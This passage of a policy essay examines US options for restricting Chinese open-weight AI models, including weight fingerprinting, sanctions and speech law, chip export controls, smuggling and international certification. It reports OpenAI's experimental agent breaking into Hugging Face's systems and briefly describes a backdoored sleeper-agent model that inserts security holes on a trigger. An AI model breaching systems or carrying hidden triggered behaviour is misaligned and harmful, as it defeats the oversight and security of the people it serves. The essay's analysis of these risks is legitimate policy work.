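where the top is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists. Identical models score 1, while two models trained separately usually score close to 0. If further training shifts the weights by 1 per cent of their overall length in an unrelated direction, the copy still scores about 0.99995. Someone trying to hide the origin can reorder the model's internal units, which leaves its answers unchanged but spoils the comparison until the investigator works out the new order. That is extra work for both sides, and most companies have no reason to bother.

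Getting hold of the suspected copy is harder. A company that sells access to its model doesn't need to show anyone the weights, so an investigator without a court order can examine only the model's answers. Similar answers are weak evidence, because a model distilled from Qwen may answer like Qwen without containing any of its weights.

Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a ban on Chinese models covers modified versions of them. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. A ban on models "developed in China" might not cover it. A broader definition could, but it would also apply to companies that built on such a derivative without knowing its origin. The most practical rule would require companies to record which model they started from, with penalties for false records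 exposed by an audit or lawsuit. Some of the House committees' recommendations are meant to give the government more information about which models are in use.

### What the United States has done

The most direct proposal is Senator Hawley's January 2025 bill to ban AI imports from China, including intellectual property developed there. Its penalties, borrowed from export-control law, include up to 20 years in prison. The wording seems broad enough to cover downloading model weights, but Congress has not passed the bill.

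Officials have more often discussed the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations to which Americans may not send controlled goods or technology without a licence. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* says that if the department listed Chinese laboratories, American companies would probably need a licence to use their technology. That is doubtful, because the list restricts only what is sent to a listed company. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and Americans can still download its weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls still work at the right chokepoints. A listing can make it harder for Zhipu to buy chips for its next model, but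 it doesn't stop Americans from using the weights Zhipu has already published.

Financial sanctions would go further by forbidding Americans to deal with a company at all. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to create Kimi K3, and threatened sanctions, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. That month, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to add more Chinese companies to the Entity List. Reuters reported that the administration had taken no punitive action by late November.

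The US government has acted through procurement. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. It published the order only in October 2026, but the order took effect in late July, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology, as IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) explains, so agencies must now identify those products themselves. They can request an exception 60 days in advance with a "compelling justification", according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. Some other parts of government have their own rules, including limits in the intelligence agencies and a ban by the Defense Information Systems Agency, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek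 AI tools banned from US government agency systems*.

The DHS order names only one Chinese developer, DeepSeek. In September Reuters found a federal website using an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed regulations, which the order would not have prevented. According to Yeni Şafak, the House committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

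| Measure | Whom it binds | Effect on published weights | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley's import ban | Anyone who brings in Chinese AI technology | Would probably make a new download illegal | Bill, not passed |
| Entity List | Anyone sending controlled goods or technology to a listed company | None | In force for Zhipu; discussed for other laboratories |
| Financial sanctions | Americans dealing with the company | Would stop payments; effect on free downloads unclear | Threatened |
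| Procurement ban | Federal civilian agencies and their suppliers | Removes DeepSeek from agency systems | In force |
| Supply-chain rule | American companies using the technology | Could ban sale or commercial use | Drafted in 2025, then dropped |
| Security advisory | Nobody | None, except by discouraging use | One issued in September 2026, on distillation |
| Liability for hosts | American cloud companies | Would make hosting risky | Discussed |
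| Public disclosure | Companies that use Chinese models | None, except by discouraging use | Discussed |

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of copying American models and recommend defences against copying. That scope is narrower than the title may suggest to a worried customer. Officials had also discussed a separate warning about the security of Chinese laboratories.

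The White House discussed an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed that the models were secure and accepted legal responsibility for any failure. These conditions would have worked much like a ban, because no careful lawyer would approve that guarantee for any large model, American or Chinese.

The mildest proposal is to require disclosure. Three people told Reuters in November that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

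### Speech and sanctions law

American law gives the government the most freedom in choosing what it buys, and much less in restricting what private people read or publish. The law is unsettled on whether model weights count as something people read or publish.

The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code, the text that programmers write. The government told him he needed an export licence, and he sued. In May 1999 two of three appeal judges ruled in his favour. They held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other. They also held that the licensing scheme unconstitutionally restrained speech before publication, because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion and courts could not review their refusals.

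The ruling's legal force is weak, although it is often described as establishing that code is speech. The court withdrew the opinion later that year so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing. However, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers source code.

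The Bernstein judges also limited their reasoning to source code and did not rule on the machine-readable version of a program. Model weights seem closer to the machine-readable version, since nobody can learn an idea by reading 700 billion numbers the way a cryptographer can by reading source code. But scientists publish weights to share results and study them to find out how models work, and models mainly produce text. No court appears to have settled the question for weights.

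Even if weights are speech, the government could still regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeal court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A Chinese company in Beijing has no First Amendment rights, but an import ban might infringe Americans' right to receive foreign publications. The Supreme Court recognised that right in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only to people who asked for it.

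Sanctions law may not cover downloads of published weights. Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners in an emergency. Congress exempted informational materials in 1988, and in 1994 it extended the exemption to cover them "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The statute's examples include films, tapes, compact discs and news feeds. Someone defending a download could argue that weights qualify because they are a finished file of numbers, published free to everyone. The government would answer that weights are a working tool, like a navigation program, and that Congress had books and films in mind.

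In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the Commerce Department's restrictions on TikTok, partly because they would have indirectly restricted the videos that users exchanged, which were covered by the exemption for informational materials. But in 2024 the department used related emergency powers to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software and updates to Americans, without penalising people who kept using the software. The department's abandoned draft rules on Chinese models relied on supply-chain powers and would probably have faced a dispute over whether weights are more like TikTok videos or antivirus software.

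The exemption limits only the president's emergency powers, so Congress can avoid it by passing a law. In 2024 Congress passed a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting companies. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, relying mainly on the risk that China would collect data about some 170 million American users. A law aimed at hosts of Chinese models could copy this design. But when a company runs downloaded weights on an American server, data doesn't have to go to China, so the government would have to prove a different danger.

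A disclosure rule is more likely to survive in court. In *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), a federal appeals court upheld a rule requiring meat labels to say where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. A year later the same court struck down part of a rule requiring companies to declare whether their products had been found free of minerals that finance war in central Africa. A required statement such as "this service uses Qwen, made by Alibaba" resembles the meat label, and would be much easier to defend than a required statement that Qwen is unsafe.

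### Would a restriction make Americans safer?

Supporters of restriction can point to the models' behaviour. When CAISI asked one DeepSeek model for help with hacking and online scams, from hijacking webcams to romance fraud, it complied every time, while comparable American models refused nearly every request, according to Just Security. The House committees add that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's published model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also describe attacks on South Korean banks in September and October 2026 in which the attacker, according to public reports, used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

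These are good reasons to wish that nobody had published the weights, but weaker reasons to stop Americans from using them, since an American import ban would not have prevented the South Korean attacks or similar attacks launched from abroad on American banks.

A ban would do more against flaws that harm the model's own users. A developer could train a model to behave well in every test but misbehave when given a particular trigger. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated this in 2024 with a model that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. The House committees argue that Chinese models may have properties that ordinary evaluations miss. Uren finds this part of their report "a bit handwavy", since hidden flaws are a risk in any AI system, wherever its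 developers are. He is right that the problem is general, but a hostile government would have a motive to plant such a flaw in models used by a rival's banks and power companies, which justifies more caution there than in a restaurant-booking app.

Much of the evidence in the DHS order concerns DeepSeek's own service rather than its published weights. The department cited the company's storage of user data in China and security holes in its iPhone app. Neither problem arises when the weights run on an American server. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology, argues in Semafor that the safety question is "who owns and operates" the server. Knowing who runs the server settles where the data goes, but not whether the model itself contains a hidden flaw.

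The committees also argue that China is using cheap models to make foreign companies depend on it, as many small American telephone companies came to depend on Huawei. They note that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A company can keep using weights it has already downloaded under a permissive licence such as GLM-5.2's, even if Zhipu disappears. Customers of Anthropic's Fable had no such protection in June 2026. But companies still depend on the developer for future versions, and one that has fitted its software to Kimi may need months to replace it if Moonshot stops publishing. Cheap Chinese models may also take the customers that American open-weight developers need to survive.

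Opponents of a ban say it would raise costs for American start-ups while their foreign competitors kept using the cheap models. Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies made this argument in a July 2026 letter that called such a ban a "tax on intelligence". Nvidia, Microsoft and Dell signed another letter in favour of open models. All the signatories have a commercial interest, since start-ups want low prices and Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, but the basic economic argument is sound. A company that can run and alter a model itself can also do things that no hosted service allows. Airbnb told the committees that closed models allowed "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility".

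JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer and venture capitalist writing for the Atlantic Council, gives the best example of defensive use. After OpenAI's experimental agent broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted an AI model to help analyse the attack. Hosted models refused the work, so the company ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems. A good enough American open-weight model would have worked just as well, but Uren thinks none of the available ones is good enough. A ban could include an exception for security research, but a company under attack can't wait weeks for a permit.

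Schnapper-Casteras recommends that governments punish harmful conduct rather than regulate the models. This works when governments can identify and punish the offender, such as someone who opens fraudulent accounts in the United States. It offers little protection against a planted flaw, because the damage has happened by the time anyone can identify the conduct.

### Warnings and substitutes

Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the government would not need a ban. He expected warnings and unclear legal risk to be enough for "every regulated enterprise" to back away from Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. A bank's compliance staff, for example, gain little by defending an unusual choice of software to an inspector. Ball also warned against frightening the large cloud companies into dropping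 Chinese models, because that would "drive startups to sketchier providers". A start-up that now rents Kimi from Microsoft might then use an obscure foreign host that keeps poor records and may send the data to China.

His first prediction has some support. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere told the House committees it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", although no law required it to. But SpaceX, which bought Anysphere in August, develops its own Grok models and had a commercial reason to use them instead. The second prediction is untested because the government has not driven the large hosts away. It is plausible for start-ups, which care a lot about price and have little to lose, and it matches what Gomes expects of restrictions in general. OpenAI would gain if fewer companies used Chinese models, so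 Ball's willingness to leave the large hosts alone makes his argument more credible.

Government warnings that create fear without stating a standard give a company no way to show that its use is safe. A careful firm running Qwen on a sealed server then faces as much suspicion as a careless one using DeepSeek's app. Published tests and a required record of each product's base model would be fairer and would give the government more information.

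Neither approach removes the reason companies choose these models. The House committees also recommend a national programme for American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing, guaranteed federal purchases and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Uren thinks this is the best idea in their report, but suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic's lobbyists will dislike the provision for training on their models' outputs. A comparable American model at about the same price would weaken demand for Kimi, much as the legal English Bible weakened demand for Tyndale's smuggled New Testament. But the programme would also release another set of capable weights that anyone, including criminals, could download.

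## Can control of chips and cloud computing stop developers from moving or catching up?

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which run together for months in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. A government can find those data centres and the companies that sold the chips, but it can't recall a published model, which can be copied in an hour or two over a fast internet connection.

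A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the revoked American reporting order, would keep roughly 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips busy for 100 days. This estimate assumes that in real training an H100, which analysts use as a unit for measuring other chips, achieves perhaps 40 per cent of its rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

### From the chip designer to the data centre

Nvidia designs its chips in California but does not make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips, using machines from a few suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. One supplier, the Dutch company ASML, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. This memory comes mainly from two South Korean companies and one American one.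 Other companies assemble the chips into servers and sell them to data centres. Officials have few companies to monitor at the early steps of this supply chain, because a handful hold almost the whole market.

American export law covers many chips that never enter the United States. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains the "foreign direct product rule", under which the United States claims jurisdiction over a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American designs, software or equipment. TSMC therefore needs American permission to send an advanced AI chip from Taiwan to Beijing. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the rule to many foreign chip-making machines that contain even one American integrated circuit, and told exporters to presume that all such machines do.

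TSMC obeys US export controls because it would struggle to make advanced chips without American software and machines. Few other countries have this kind of leverage. The Dutch government can stop ASML's exports, but Britain and France have no comparable way to stop Nvidia's.

### Could a leading American company leave?

OpenAI has warned that strict rules would drive AI development elsewhere. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the non-profit AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the largest American developers could not go. According to the paper, a company that wanted to escape American control completely would have to move its chips, money, staff and model weights, and the president could block most of this without asking Congress.

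Chips are the hardest asset for a frontier company to move abroad. Taking a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the owner keeps it. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, but a frontier company would need to move millions, out of data centres that officials can easily watch. The company also could not simply buy new chips abroad, because the government could threaten to cut off any manufacturer that supplied it.

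The president can also use the emergency powers behind most American sanctions to block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, such as a relocating company's payments to foreign landlords, suppliers and banks. If these were blocked, American banks, shipping companies and advisers would break the law by helping the company, and any foreign bank that does business in the United States would have good reason to refuse it an account.

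Staff could leave individually with their own savings, but hundreds of people can't plan a joint departure in secret, and Redwood Research doubts that they would remember enough to compete with companies that still had their weights and data. The weights would fit in a suitcase, so the argument relies on deterrence. Moving them would be a crime, and investigators would be suspicious of a strong model that appeared without a long training run.

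The argument is convincing for chips but weaker for weights. When the Commerce Department rewrote its chip rules in November 2026, it removed a Biden-era export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Officials can still restrict a particular company's models by letter, as they did with Anthropic in June. But without a standing rule, this works only if they send the letter before the weights are exported.

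Redwood Research also assumes that a company would lose its competitive position if it fled without its assets. Under a total ban on frontier training, the company would have no such position left at home, so fleeing without its assets would look better than it does now. It would still need chips, so chip controls matter more to the argument than financial ones.

The government would also have to want to stop the company from leaving. Redwood Research expects that it would, even if the company were moving to an ally, and notes that the United States used sanctions to make European companies comply with its Iran policy. The government would probably step in if lawmakers had banned the work because they feared the resulting system, but it might let the company leave if they only wanted to keep a product away from American consumers.

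### Slower moves, new companies and smaller countries

A company could also move gradually, by building new data centres and hiring abroad while its American data centres aged. The Biden administration's rule would have limited this by making companies keep at least half their computing power in the United States, but the Commerce Department never enforced it and has now formally withdrawn it. Redwood Research expects a gradual departure to provoke a backlash too, but it is less clear which step would do so, since each new data centre would have an ordinary business reason.

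The new rules still discourage American developers from moving their headquarters abroad. They require a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, but exempt recipients whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An American developer can therefore build up computing power in Malaysia, but would lose the exemption for later shipments if it moved its headquarters there.

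These restrictions do not stop people from founding a new company abroad, because it would have no chips to export or headquarters to move. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later based his own start-up there. Both cases show that experienced researchers can raise money outside the United States, though the founders were not fleeing a ban. Mistral has not caught up with the leading American companies, so talent and money are evidently not enough to do so within three years.

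The United States cannot forbid its citizens to emigrate, and researchers have gone abroad to avoid restrictions before, as Walter Gilbert's team did for a month in 1978. The government can still regulate what Americans do abroad. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help make advanced chips at certain Chinese factories, wherever they live. Congress could pass a similar rule for AI training, but many leading researchers are not American and could go home without breaking it.

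A country like Britain would find it much harder than America to keep its developers. If Britain banned frontier training, a London start-up could rent chips in Texas and its founders could move to San Francisco. American export rules would not stop this, since the chips are already in America. Britain could threaten to seize the company's British assets, but the company might have little there besides an office lease. Redwood Research's argument depends on American control of chips and banking, so little of it applies to other countries.

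Past warnings that AI companies or their staff would leave are weak evidence of what companies would do under a ban. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which would have meant withdrawing a product rather than moving a laboratory. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI argued that a California AI safety bill could make engineers and entrepreneurs leave the state. The governor vetoed the bill. California passed a milder law a year later, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

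Redwood Research says companies have already used the threat of relocation to resist regulation, and expects the threat to lose its force once governments understand how easily they could block a move. The companies' record gives some reason to doubt their warnings, but the rules they complained about were far milder than a halt. State governments have more reason to worry about relocation than national ones, because moving from California to Texas requires no export licence.

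### Chips for Chinese developers

Keeping American companies at home would not affect Zhipu or Moonshot, which are already abroad. To slow them, the United States relies on their need for chips. They can get American chips with or without US permission, use Chinese chips, or rent chips in a third country.

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an improved H100, to approved Chinese customers. Applicants had to show that the sale would not reduce the supply available to Americans, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but IFP, a Washington think tank, found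 that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful documented clusters still ran mainly on chips of its generation in December 2025.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. None had reached a buyer by May, and in July a Commerce official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The Chinese government was partly responsible for the low numbers. In August it let in a limited number of H200s and required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200s.

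The condition about American supply would have almost no effect if the United States halted its own frontier training. American labs buy a large share of the best chips, and if they stopped, Nvidia would have many left over and a strong incentive to lobby for permission to sell them abroad. Without tighter export controls than those in force today, a halt would make chips cheaper for the foreign developers the United States was supposed to stay ahead of.

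Smuggling has probably supplied far more than licensed sales. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China received between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents in breach of American controls through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

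Trade records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

Chip controls can keep China's total computing power far below America's and still fail to prevent a particular model from being trained. Broadcom, which helps Google make its own AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is three times the median estimate for all the chips smuggled to China through 2025. But a twentieth of those smuggled chips, about 33,000, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in three months if one developer had them all in one place.

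### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business, shows how slowly enforcement can work. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. American officials began investigating in 2024 whether it had also smuggled chips into China. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, 17 months before the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it.

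The United States blacklisted Megaspeed only after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. No court has ruled on that suspicion. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly blamed the Commerce Department for the delay, while Trump said the Commerce Secretary had been careful not to upset China. Officials had enough information to act earlier but disagreed about whether to use it.

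Chris McGuire, a former White House official, questioned whether the US blacklisting of Megaspeed would stop the company from buying AI chips, because the listing omitted a footnote that extends such restrictions to foreign-made goods. The omission probably matters little for the best chips. The Tom's Hardware article *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate rule already covers them worldwide, wherever they are made.

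Countries that the chips pass through can help enforce controls if they have a reason to. Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips entering or leaving the country since July 2025, according to Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*. After the Megaspeed listing, Malaysia's trade ministry said it would tell local data centres not to host or serve any of the seven listed companies. Malaysia wants to keep its data-centre industry, which depends on access to American chips.

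### Chinese chips

China could escape these controls by making enough chips of its own. Huawei is its main AI chip designer, and SMIC, its main manufacturer, cannot buy the most advanced chip-making machines. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, figures the paper considers very aggressive. Even then, Huawei's chips would provide only about 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are better and its output is growing too.

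SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a higher estimate of what Chinese factories could make. It calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Huawei's processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them, leaving none for phone chips or anything else. The processors would also need high-bandwidth memory, and the United States has restricted its export to China since December 2024. The two estimates are compatible because China may be able to make many more processors than it can turn into working AI chips.

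The comparison with Nvidia's output also matters less if the danger is one large training run. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives better reasons to doubt that China could do such a run, at least for 2025. Domestic chips were spread among many developers and often had defects, which made large-scale training much harder, though not impossible. Chinese companies still trained models that trailed the American frontier by only four to eight months in 2026. The chip shortage may have kept them from getting closer, and it would be one reason to expect slower foreign progress after an American halt.

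### Renting chips in another country

American rules left open the remote use of chips, which could involve large deals. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech rented about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer chips in Indonesia under a deal worth around $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. The American government's accusations against Moonshot also include using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

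Until recently, renting computing power to Chinese companies seemed to be legal. The Commerce Department had advised that such rentals were not exports, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The department's interim rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts the supply of chips instead. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

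According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), that amount equals 758 H100s, or five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 servers. INF Tech reportedly rented 32 such racks, almost seven times the limit. In 100 days, 758 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. The limit is therefore low enough to cover projects much smaller than frontier training. Linked data centres count together towards it. Operators that already provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. But the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported.

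The rule's legal basis is uncertain, and WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of it. The Commerce Department had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over remote use, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it if the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January.

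The department also claims that, since 2023, this renting has been illegal where a Chinese company was the main user of a data centre's chips. A data-centre operator that relied on the department's earlier advice would have a good argument in court. Nvidia has already told customers that it won't sell to anyone who rents more than half of their AI chips to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Congress may settle the matter, as Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers want the annual defence bill to ban Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips.

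### What a cloud provider can check

Rules on renting computing power work only if data centres know who their customers are. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud providers check who their large customers are, keep records and refuse those that break the rules, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. A provider already bills for the use of its chips, so it knows roughly how much computing power a customer has used. It can probably develop ways to tell whether the customer is training a model or running one. But it can't see what data the customer trained on, or whether they tested the model for dangerous abilities, without access to the customer's code.

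Cloud providers could often enforce a development licence. If a customer without one tried to book 29,000 H100s for 100 days, the provider would notice and could refuse. This check is less useful when a developer owns its data centres, as Google does, because the company would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues also warn that developers could move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopted the same system.

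The November rule is meant to get round this problem through chip sellers, who must obtain a foreign data centre's customer checks, including checks for Chinese ownership or control. If the data centre cannot or will not provide them, the law presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt. A data centre in Thailand that wants new Nvidia chips therefore has to screen its customers even if Thai law doesn't require it. This works only while the data centre wants more chips, and it doesn't affect a Chinese data centre that uses smuggled or domestic ones.

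### What chip controls can't hold

Chip controls do little to stop people from running a model once someone has published it. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 7.4 × 10¹³ operations. Training V3 took as much computing as 45 billion such answers.

Even for training, a fixed threshold weakens over time because developers keep getting the same performance from less computing. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. They measured performance by how well models predict text, so the compute needed for dangerous abilities may fall at a different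 rate.

Suppose that a dangerous ability today takes a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the law requires a licence above 10²⁶. After t months, the same ability takes

5 × 10²⁶ × 2^(−t/h)

operations, where h is the halving time in months. The table uses Ho and colleagues' central estimate and both ends of their interval.

| Halving time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Needs no licence after |
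|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 12 months |
| 8 months | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 19 months |
| 14 months | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 8.4 × 10²⁵ | 33 months |

On the central estimate, a developer could build the dangerous model without a licence after about a year and a half. A training run that at first takes 145,000 H100s for 100 days would need about 6,400 after three years. A smuggler who moves a few thousand chips at a time could supply that many.

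Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that continues and the compute needed for a dangerous training run halves every eight months, the run's share of new supply will be about 360 times smaller after three years. To prevent the run, customs officers and cloud providers would have to detect activity that makes up an ever smaller fraction of the trade.

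The threshold would still catch the newest models if leading developers kept using more compute, so it suits a government that wants to supervise frontier developers. A government that wants to keep a particular ability from spreading would have to lower the threshold regularly or start with a very low one. At the central rate, and assuming a 100-day run, it would be about five years before the example model fit within the November rule's limit of 758 H100s. But such a low limit also catches many companies that are far from the frontier, giving each a reason to look for a supplier outside American control.

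## Could agreements between countries close the remaining routes?

Chip controls can't reach suppliers who need nothing from the restricting country, but those suppliers' own governments can regulate them. Governments could agree to regulate their developers, either through an international body that checks every country's rules or through a treaty among the few countries able to train frontier models. A single powerful country could also make access to its chips depend on other countries' laws.

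### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or models. Each government would license its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the government's rules met an agreed minimum and were enforced. Members would ban imports of goods that incorporate AI from uncertified countries, and could also ban chip exports to those countries. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, makes the import ban one of the standards for certification, so a member that kept importing such goods could lose its own certificate.

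Aviation already works somewhat like this. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration judged that Mexico's aviation authority no longer met international safety standards. Until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023, no Mexican airline could add flights to the United States, however safe it was. This gave the airlines a reason to press their government for better oversight.

How much a country gains by staying out depends on how many others have joined. Suppose a country could earn 4 billion dollars a year by hosting developers that nobody else will license, and makes 10 billion from exporting goods that contain AI. If members buy 30 per cent of those exports, staying out costs it 3 billion, so it stays out. Once members buy more than 40 per cent, it does better to join, and then the remaining outsiders lose its market too. Membership of the Montreal Protocol grew partly in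 this way. But a government that expects frontier AI to give it a decisive military advantage may value that above its entire export trade, in which case no number of members would persuade it. (The figures are illustrative.)

Customs officers would struggle to enforce the import ban. They can't tell by inspecting a car whether its software contains a model from an uncertified country, let alone whether an engineer used such a model to design the brakes. The Montreal Protocol's members dropped a similar ban, on goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, for much the same reason. The organisation could also check a country's laws more easily than it could detect that the country's officials were ignoring an unlicensed developer.

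The plan would not stop downloads, because a free file doesn't pass through customs. It would cover foreign hosted services only if members extended the import ban from goods to services. It also exempts AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, so a certified government could build a system that its companies are barred from building. This exemption is acceptable if the aim is to protect the public from unsafe products, but not if the aim is to prevent the system from existing.

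Reviews of new models in the United States were voluntary in 2026, so a strict organisation would have to refuse a certificate to the country that designs most of the world's AI chips. Without American participation, the threat to withhold chips would be weak.

### A treaty between the leading countries

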